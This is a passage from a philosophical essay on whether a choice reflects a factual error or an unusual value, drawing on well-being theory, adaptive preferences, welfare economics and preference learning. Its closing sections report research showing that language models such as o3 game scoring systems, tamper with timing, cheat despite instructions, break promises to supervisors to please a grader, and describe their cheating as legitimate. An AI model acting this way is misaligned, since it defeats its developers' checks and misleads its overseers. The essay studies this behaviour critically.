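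Often the most accurate way to convey what an option is like is to let the person experience it. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. In his example, someone who has had several kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. An adviser therefore can't sample all her possible first kisses, or all her possible lives, one after another.

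Even if we wiped her memory after each life and restored all the memories at the end, remembering a sheltered life alongside a hundred adventurous ones wouldn't be much like having lived only the sheltered one. It is also unclear whose outlook she should use to compare the lives.

A defender could reply by requiring less information. In his later article, Sobel points out that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and that the philosopher David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. To choose between walking and swimming, Ana needs a good idea of both, but she doesn't need to sample every life she could lead. This is much more realistic, but her informed aims might change again if she learned more, so the account's verdict on her ends is less final than it would be with full information.

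In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a different problem. People with different personalities appreciate different things, so Ana's informed self might need traits that Ana lacks to see what is good about being a hermit or a politician. With enough of these traits, the informed self would be almost a stranger, and Ana could ask why she should take a stranger's advice. An informed self who had known many richer lives might even pity Ana so much that she wanted Ana's life to end.

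Railton can answer part of this, because his adviser has to say what she would want if she were about to be in Ana's position. Rosati's own answer, as Sobel describes it, gives Ana more control, because an idealised desire counts only if it would arise in conditions that Ana, when sober and aware, accepts as authoritative. For example, she might trust what she would want after a night's sleep and a long talk with a physiotherapist, but not what she would want after living a thousand lives.

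Rosati's proposal fits the internal standard well, because Ana's present attitudes determine which corrections she has to accept. But it can't expose a bad end in someone who rejects every process that would change it. If Ana in version C thinks that only people who have had a long streak are qualified to judge steps, she has ruled out most of her critics.

### Enoch's dilemma

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks desires *make* things good should care about idealised desires. He compares desires to a watch. Charging the battery makes the watch more reliable because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Likewise, information could make Ana's desires more reliable only if there were a fact about her good that didn't depend on them.

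Enoch concludes that any theory that bases a person's good on her desires faces a dilemma. Using her actual desires has a clear rationale but gives absurd results, such as that drinking petrol is good for a man who mistakes it for gin. Using idealised desires gives better results, but the only good explanation of the improvement is that information helps people detect value that was already there.

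Enoch considers several defences of idealising. A theorist might idealise simply because it gives the right answers, but Enoch replies that a theory needs some other rationale, since many theories could be built to give the same answers. The theorist might also point out that people generally trust informed desires more. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value. He is more lenient towards philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many supporters of full-information accounts do this.

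Sobel agrees that idealisation helps us get something right, but he says this is what the option is like, not how valuable it is. To test which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might have her clean her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. These precautions help her find out what each flavour is like. We can see their point without having any view about which flavour is best, and we could even run the test blind.

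Sobel says that a desire based on a false picture is in a sense not a desire for the thing as it really is. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines. Correcting her picture lets her desires respond to the marriage she would actually have, and nobody needs a separate theory of good marriages to justify the correction.

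Sobel also denies that a person's informed desires must seem foreign to her. Travellers who ask local people where to eat don't feel threatened by the desires the answers might give them. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* holds that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. But people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, as a smoker might from his craving, so counting every actual desire is a poor way to meet this condition.

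Enoch defended his argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. Sobel's answer seems to justify correcting a desire that depends on a false picture, even if the desire is for an end. It gives less support for overruling a desire whose holder already has an accurate picture. In version C, Ana may know exactly what a day of 10,000 steps is like and what it does to her knees, so that her desire is already for the thing as it is. If more vivid information removed that desire, it would do so by changing her, as the surgical films did, and accuracy would give us no reason to prefer the later desire.

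Enoch raises a similar challenge to Hubin, who counts only intrinsic desires, by asking why some actual desires should matter and others not. The internal standard faces the same challenge because it counts only terminal aims. Its defenders can answer that people hold instrumental aims only as means to other aims. If Ana wants steps only for her health, and they are ruining it, she already has grounds to drop them. The standard therefore treats her instrumental aim as she does, as having no authority of its own.

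### Counting only the desires people have

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, avoids the dilemma by keeping actual desires and denying that the results are absurd. He defends a simple theory that counts only basic desires, his name for terminal aims. Each satisfied desire is good for the person, and each frustrated one bad for her, in proportion to its intensity. Her lifetime welfare is the sum of these values. A desire counts as satisfied only if she still has it when she gets what she wanted.

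The usual objection concerns ill-informed desires. Heathwood imagines that he is thirsty and wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. He grants that the desire to quench his thirst is basic, even though drinking might seem to be only a means. Suppose satisfying that desire is worth 5, leaving it unsatisfied is worth −5, and the illness would frustrate other desires worth a total of −30. Drinking then gives him 5 − 30 = −25, compared with −5 for staying thirsty, so quenching his thirst is good in itself but bad all things considered.

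He supports this by comparing the first few minutes of each life, before the illness begins, when drinking is clearly better. He treats the fear of a dentist's drill similarly. If he were going to die right after the appointment whether or not he went, it would be better for him to skip it.

On this theory, information matters only because it shows which life contains the better balance of satisfaction and frustration. Nobody has to imagine a fully informed self, so the objections of Velleman, Sobel and Rosati don't apply.

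The theory also supports a criticism of version C. Suppose that when Ana meets her target, she gains 6 a day from her love of steps and loses 5 to knee pain, a net gain of 1. If she had never bought the counter, she would have gained 7 a day, 4 from better health and 3 from time with her sister. Heathwood can say that buying the counter was bad for her, even if she has since lost all interest in what she gave up.

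But this goes beyond the internal standard, because it compares satisfying the desires she has with satisfying desires she would have had. The Ana of version C may see no reason to care about the total. A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes her attitude seem sensible. Someone offers to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. Every morning you will have an intense desire for an injection, and you will always have a supply. Accepting would add a strong, satisfied desire to every day of your life, but most people would refuse.

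Heathwood sets this case aside in the 2005 article, but his later paper *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) suggests an answer. There he distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only the second kind of desire matters for well-being. On this view, an addict who reaches for the needle without finding it attractive would gain nothing. Ana would also gain nothing from finishing her steps if she only felt driven to, but she would benefit if she loved them.

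Rawls imagined a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Heathwood accepts that this man is well off if he gets what he wants, even if the desire is pointless, and that stopping him from counting would harm him. He explains our discomfort by saying that we also rank lives by achievement, dignity and excellence, and the grass counter does badly on those scales. A critic who says that his *welfare* is low as well would need a standard that doesn't depend on his desires.

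### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit invented a man whose aims seem much worse than the grass counter's. He cares about his pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a mildly painful one on a Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a conventional name for a day. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

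Suppose it is Monday, and the agony of the Tuesday operation scores −100 and the mild pain of the Wednesday one scores −1, based on how strongly he will object to each when it comes. The Tuesday operation scores 0 by his aims on Monday, and the Wednesday one scores −1. He therefore books Tuesday, which is not an error by the internal standard.

But his plan may have a practical flaw. The philosopher Sharon Street distinguished two readings of the story, according to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that proposes a third. In one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged on Monday. Unless he arranges to be locked in, he will leave the clinic on Tuesday morning and have the mild operation on Wednesday instead. If the burden of locking himself in is greater than 1, he should have booked Wednesday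 from the start. So he may be making an instrumental error, but only in how he arranges to be tortured.

If he spent Monday vividly imagining the operation in detail, he might begin to dread it, and Brandt would then call his earlier indifference irrational. But if he remained indifferent, Brandt would have to call that indifference rational. Brandt's verdict therefore depends on how he happens to respond to the exercise.

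Heathwood's theory counts against the Tuesday operation without idealising anyone. The man will desperately want the pain to stop on Tuesday, and that desire will be frustrated while he has it. Summed over his life, Tuesday is 99 points worse than Wednesday. But the sum gives his desires on Tuesday the same weight as his desires on Monday, and he doesn't accept that on Monday. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, examines whether future agony can give someone a reason now if he doesn't now care about it. A critic who says it can adds a principle about time to the man's own aims, but needn't add a list of things that are good for everyone.

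In a 2009 article, Street defended what she calls the ideally coherent eccentric, someone with very strange values but no false beliefs or inconsistencies. She thinks that what matters to a person depends on that person's own evaluative outlook, so a coherent man who doesn't care on Monday about agony on Tuesday makes no mistake. His case may seem horrifying partly because of details that the story leaves open. If he wouldn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, it is hard to see why we should call it agony. If he would mind it then, we may be reacting to the conflict between his earlier and later selves. Street's position still commits her to saying that if he really is coherent, he has no reason on Monday to avoid the operation.

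We could avoid this conclusion by using an external benchmark on which agony is bad for anyone who suffers it. We could then tell him on Monday that he is about to do something terrible to himself, even if his plan were flawless.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Nobody is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but many people have had to adjust to having very little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Preferences adjusted to limited options are called adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers cite them as a reason not to measure well-being by happiness, since a person may be content with very little because she has stopped hoping for more.

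*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that the term covers several states that development workers need to tell apart. Suppose Meera lives in a poor household, eats last, and is undernourished. She might believe that women need much less food than men. If she wants to be strong enough to work, her mistake is factual, like Ana's in version A.

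Or she might know that she needs more food and want it, but leave it because her husband would beat her for taking it. Then she may be making no error. She has chosen the best of some terrible options, and she needs better ones. She might instead have lost her appetite while still wanting to be strong. Her appetite is then a poor guide to what serves her aims, and she has reason to eat anyway.

Finally, Meera might value going without. She might think that a good wife denies herself, and accept the harm she knows this does to her body. This is the only version in which one of her ends has adapted, and the internal standard gives no grounds for criticizing it.

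Elster focused on how such preferences arise. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, without deciding to or noticing the change. But a preference that arises this way isn't necessarily bad for the person who has it, just as an end that began as a proxy can be a good one. A man who goes blind may come to love music more than he ever loved painting, and a footballer who isn't good enough to play professionally may find that she would rather coach. Both have adapted to their limits, perhaps without meaning to, and most people would admire them for it.

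For this reason, the philosopher Serene Khader argues that we need some idea of human flourishing to identify harmful adaptive preferences. On her account, these preferences are inconsistent with basic flourishing, develop in conditions that don't support it, and might change if people thought them over and lived in better conditions.

The last part resembles a full-information test. A fully informed Meera would probably want her actual self to eat, so a defender of Railton might say that Khader doesn't need the idea of flourishing. But if her devotion survived full information, Railton would have to accept that going hungry was good for her.

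The result also depends on which experiences count. Khader asks what Meera would want after a few years of having enough to eat. A well-fed woman who spent a few years in a famine might learn to want less, but nobody takes that as evidence that less would be good for her. If we trust only the first change, it is because we already think people are better off when they have enough to eat. Asking what each woman would want after experiencing both conditions raises Sobel's problem again, because we would still have to choose whose outlook should decide between them.

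An external benchmark that includes adequate nutrition explains why hunger is bad for Meera even if she embraces it. It gives an aid worker grounds for concern even if he finds no mistake in her beliefs or reasoning, but it doesn't entitle him to make her eat. Khader calls her approach *deliberative* perfectionism, and she wants development workers to reason with the people they are trying to help. This is partly a matter of respect and partly because the workers could easily be wrong about what Meera values. For example, if she takes a second helping as soon as her husband stops objecting, she probably never valued going without as an end.

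## Can an error be told apart from an unusual value?

An aid worker who sees Meera leave her food can't tell from that alone whether she fears her husband, is wrong about nutrition, or values going without. Similarly, someone who watches Ana walk can't tell whether she wants the steps themselves or wants health and wrongly believes that steps are enough. Only the second is an error by the internal standard.

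### Many explanations of the same conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that conduct alone can't show whether a person has made an error or has an unusual value. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which records how much she wants to take each action in each situation, and a planner *D*, which turns the reward function into conduct. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. Applying *D* to *R* gives her policy, *D*(*R*), which lists what she would do in every situation.

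Suppose an observer already knows Ana's whole policy. For any reward function he cares to name, there is still a planner that would produce that policy from it. The proof takes one line, because he can choose a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. Here are some of the explanations open to him:

| What Ana wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Health | She does what she thinks will make her healthiest, but believes that steps are enough |
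| Steps | She does what will get her the most steps |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She always does what she wants most |
| Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| Ill health | She believes that steps are enough for health, and always does what she thinks will serve her aims worst |

The explanations that Ana wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does, fit any conduct. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she can never make an instrumental error, and Korsgaard called that theory empty. If Ana wanted ill health but also planned in reverse, she would behave just like an Ana who wants health, because the two reversals cancel out.

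Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The uncertainty could also lead someone who wants to help Ana to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is a reward function consistent with Ana's conduct by which he falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

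### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. A preference for simplicity therefore may not rule out an Ana who wants ill health and always picks the worst means to it, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated.

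A program that specifies both almost specifies the policy too, since it only has to apply one to the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The theory that Ana wants to do exactly what she does requires that program plus a line or two to give her a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it. That theory is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and so is the theory that she wants nothing.

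A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to identify which parts of her conduct are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify how strong it is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that they can't identify mistakes from the policy alone. This part of the argument is not a proof, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

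The case of the perverse Ana is easier to prove. Let −*D* be the planner that does, for any reward function, what *D* would do for the opposite one. Then

−*D*(−*R*) = *D*(*R*)

The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the original, so it is about as simple. We can't use simplicity to determine even whether Ana is for or against her own health.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, and find that this doesn't remove the problem.

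They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about a person's planner or reward function that he can't derive from her behavior. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

It matters which assumptions a critic uses. If he assumes that Ana usually does what she thinks will get her what she wants, he is making a claim about how her mind works. That claim excludes the perverse Ana without implying that health is good for anyone. If he assumes that everybody wants health deep down, he will find an error in version C, but only because he put his own benchmark into the premises.

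### Are there true values to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't work out what Ana wants, but there may still be a fact about it. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart*, the closing post of the series "Reducing Goodhart", denies that there has to be one. People are physical systems, and to infer values from a physical system we have to choose how to model it. We have to decide, for example, what to do when Ana gives different answers on different days, and how to extend her answers to situations she has never faced. Several models may fit her equally well, and Steiner thinks they can all be acceptable. He doesn't treat them as competing guesses about one true set of values.

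This makes little difference to most examples of Goodhart's law. Steiner observes that in these examples people are mostly just wrong about what pursuing the proxy will produce, and that assuming people have true values handles such cases well. On any sensible model, the officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats. Version C is less clear. We could model Ana as wanting health and being distracted by the badges, or as wanting steps, and a complete description of her brain might not support one model over the other.

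Steiner therefore recommends giving up the picture he calls Absolute Goodhart, in which we compare a proxy with someone's true values. He proposes replacing it with Relative Goodhart, in which we can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

In the comments on the opening post, a reader replied that arguments from Goodhart's law don't depend on true values existing. They are meant to show that pursuing a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, where there are true values to aim at. If there are none, the danger remains or gets worse. The same reader pointed out that values could exist even if they were very hard to infer.

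That seems a good defence of Goodhart's law as a warning. It is less help to a critic who wants to tell Ana that her step count has failed her, because he needs an end that it failed to serve. He could treat this problem like that of vague ends, and call her choice an error only if it is an error on every acceptable model of her. He could still criticise the officials in Hanoi, and Ana in version A, but he would have to suspend judgment wherever the models differ.

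A lot then depends on which models are acceptable. Steiner thinks we should learn this from how people want others to model them, and he accepts that the procedure refers back to itself. Ana probably wants others to model her as someone who sometimes makes mistakes, which rules out the stranger explanations in the table. But if she insisted that everything she did was exactly what she wanted, this approach would give a critic little basis for calling any of it an error.

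### Mistakes in welfare economics

Economists who assess public policy have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose. This works badly when people make mistakes, and Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns that the usual fix is circular. Economists identify mistaken choices by their conflict with a person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken.

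Bernheim himself proposes questioning a choice only when the chooser misunderstands how her options lead to outcomes. His example is Norma, who has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has looked in both boxes before, but she misremembers the yellow one as containing bananas, so she picks it. If she looked again, she would pick the red one.

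An economist can detect this mistake without a theory of what Norma truly wants. He compares what she believes is in the yellow box with what is in it, and then sees what she picks when both boxes are open. The same approach can work for less obvious misunderstandings. Suppose a saver turns down an investment of £100 at 6% compound interest for ten years, but would accept the same offer if it were described as paying £100 now for £179 in ten years. If he can't calculate compound interest, his response to the plainer description is the better guide to what he wants.

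Bernheim calls Norma's ranking of fruit a direct judgment and her ranking of boxes an indirect one, which is close to the distinction between terminal and instrumental aims. He argues that economic research has found fault only with indirect judgments. When an analyst complains that someone likes a thing "too much", either the complaint is about an indirect judgment or the two disagree about what makes a good life.

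So Bernheim would count Ana's walking as a mistake in version A and defer to her in version C. Version B is harder for him, as it was for Hume, because she can describe her options accurately. He might say that when she plans her week she overlooks what swimming would do for her, but then he would have to find out what she has in mind at that moment.

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences underneath. They argued that it pictures a human being as an inner rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, whose consistent preferences we would find if we could strip the shell away. Psychology gives little reason to expect that people contain such an agent.

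Suppose Ana buys cake when the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. She knows how each tastes and how it will affect her. Seeing the cake makes her want it, and this might still happen if she had unlimited information and reasoned perfectly. An economist who calls either choice a mistake has to say what Ana got wrong, and it isn't obvious that she got anything wrong.

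Bernheim can accept much of this. He doubts that people already have true preferences in their heads, and thinks they probably weigh the aspects of an experience only when they have to choose. He therefore doesn't require a person's well-informed choices to agree with each other. On his criterion, one option is unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she will pay $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, and understands it equally well in both, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

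In the canteen case, his criterion ranks neither cake nor fruit above the other. This avoids inventing an inner agent, but it gives critics no answer in some of the cases they care about.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that we should sometimes set aside even the presumption in favour of people's own ends, because those ends might make their lives go less well. For example, pursuing them might lead someone to die early or become seriously ill without getting nearly enough in return. That may be right, but whoever decides what counts as enough will need an external benchmark.

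### Giving the holder the facts

Norma's open boxes suggest a practical test. A critic can give the holder the facts he thinks she has missed and see whether she changes course. If she does, she was probably making an error, and if she doesn't, she may want something unusual.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case that suits this test. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only one hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. She decides to call, which means matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he is unlikely to hold the one hand that beats hers. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his manner, that he does hold it. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If Bob accidentally showed her a weaker hand before she decided, she would still call if she wanted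 his money, but fold if she wanted to please him.

The test works only if the critic picks a fact that matters on one reading and not on the other. Suppose a doctor tells Ana that her knees will give out within two years if she goes on like this, and she cuts her walking by half. She might do this because she wants health, or because she wants only steps and hopes to be walking at seventy. A better fact would be that swapping her last 2,000 steps each day for a swim would improve her heart without changing how many years she can keep walking.

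The test can also wrongly indicate an error if Ana gives up walking because the doctor frightened or embarrassed her, or because the facts changed what she wants, as the surgical films did to the would-be kidney donor. In either case she has stopped without discovering that walking served her old aims badly.

It can also miss errors. Ana might not believe the doctor, might agree politely and forget, or might carry on from habit. In version B, she already knows the facts, so hearing them again changes nothing, and she looks just like the Ana who wants steps for their own sake. To tell these two apart, the doctor could remove the need for planning by offering her a timetable with the pool already booked, and see whether she uses it.

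| What the doctor does | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that steps are not enough | She changes course | She carries on | She carries on |
| Also offers a ready-made timetable | She uses it | She uses it | She declines it |

These are only the most likely responses. People often go along with what others arrange for them, so even if Ana loved her step count, she might still go to the pool for a few weeks.

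It would help to know how often such things happen. Suppose the doctor has ruled out version B and thinks that versions A and C are equally likely. He also thinks that the facts would change Ana's course 70% of the time in version A and 10% of the time in version C. If she changes course, Bayes's rule gives

P(version A | she changes course) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

If she carries on, the probability of version A falls to 0.25. So her persistence is evidence that she wants steps, but not proof.

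The figures of 70% and 10% depend on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think we can't avoid. Ana's response to the doctor is just more behavior, and we could explain it either way by assuming a strange enough planner. Someone who thought that true information usually led people away from their aims might swap the two figures and conclude from her change of course that she had probably wanted steps all along. We have good reason to reject that view of people, but it doesn't come from watching Ana alone.

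### Separating goals from beliefs

Another approach is to ask Ana to choose between descriptions of what might happen. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed such a method for AI systems that infer people's preferences from their choices. A person sees two short sequences of events and picks the one she prefers. Her choice may reflect what she thinks a sequence will lead to, as Ana's did when she chose to train before each trip to the hills.

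Marklund and Van Roy score each sequence by adding what the person gets along the way to what she expects afterwards. Let *r* be her reward for each action she sees in each state, and let *F* be the future reward that she expects from the state in which the sequence ends:

score = Σ *r*(state, action) + *F*(final state)

*r* represents her goals, while *F* also reflects her beliefs, which may be false. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and must choose between two sequences. One takes the robot one step to the left, and the other takes it two steps towards the treasure. If she believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, close to the treasure, she will choose the step to the left. A system that assumed her beliefs were correct would conclude that she wanted the robot at the left edge. A system with a separate *F* can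 attribute her choice to her mistaken view of the grid.

The two parts can be separated because *F* depends only on the state in which a sequence ends. If two sequences end in the same state, *F* cancels out and Ana's choice between them depends only on *r*. We could therefore show her two possible weeks, one with 70,000 steps and one with 40,000, that leave her in the same condition on Sunday night. If she wanted steps only for her health, she would have no reason to prefer the first week. If she does prefer it, she wants the steps themselves, or something that comes with them, such as being outdoors.

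Her choices between weeks that end differently would then reveal *F*. If she expected a long streak and sore knees to lead to far more good than a doctor could justify using her own *r*, she would be making a factual error.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works under two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over whole futures. The second is that she prefers one short sequence to another exactly when she prefers the whole future that she imagines following it. The starting point must also make no difference, in the very long run, to the future she imagines. Some *r* and *F* will then match her choices, and in any pair that matches them, *r* correctly represents her goals.

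The method was tested on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the sequences in each pair ended in the same state, especially when expectations about the future strongly influenced the choices.

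This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the method makes assumptions that the theorem doesn't. It uses choices between outcomes as well as actions, and it assumes that people pick the higher-scoring sequence more often than not. If Ana always picked the week she liked less, the method would reach exactly the wrong answer.

It also assumes that she sees everything relevant about each sequence, and that her goals concern things she can see. If Ana believed that walking had hidden health benefits, she might not accept that the two weeks left her in the same condition. She would then choose the week with more steps for her health, and the method would misclassify her belief as a goal. The simulated people followed the scoring rule apart from random noise, so the experiment can't show how well the rule describes real people.

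### Language models that exploit a scoring rule

AI developers have to make the same distinction when a language model gets a high score without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and stopped the system from timing it properly. METR asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Ignorance of what the user wanted therefore can't explain the cheating in this task, though on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended. In another task, instructions not to cheat made little difference. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR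 added a request not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods that the designer had probably intended, according to the table reprinted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). But when o3 answered "no" in the first task, it was admitting a conflict with the user's aim, not an error by any aim of its own. Its conduct fits a habit left over from training as well as it fits the pursuit of a high score.

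Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly what such models pursue by changing their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task at any cost and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

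The experiment used versions of o3 saved at different stages of its training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version followed the grader's supposed preferences even when they conflicted with the leaders' supposed preferences, so a simple failure to understand what the leaders wanted is a poor explanation.

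This is the test by correction, using fictions instead of facts, and it works for the same reason as showing Alice Bob's cards. A model that follows its developers and a model that follows its grader behave alike until they believe that the two disagree. Putting the fictions in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it expects the evaluator to want.

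Even so, Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. The model would respond to the documents in the same way in either case. A model's stated reasons may not settle the question either. In a 2026 benchmark that Rogero reviews, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often described their actions as legitimate problem-solving.
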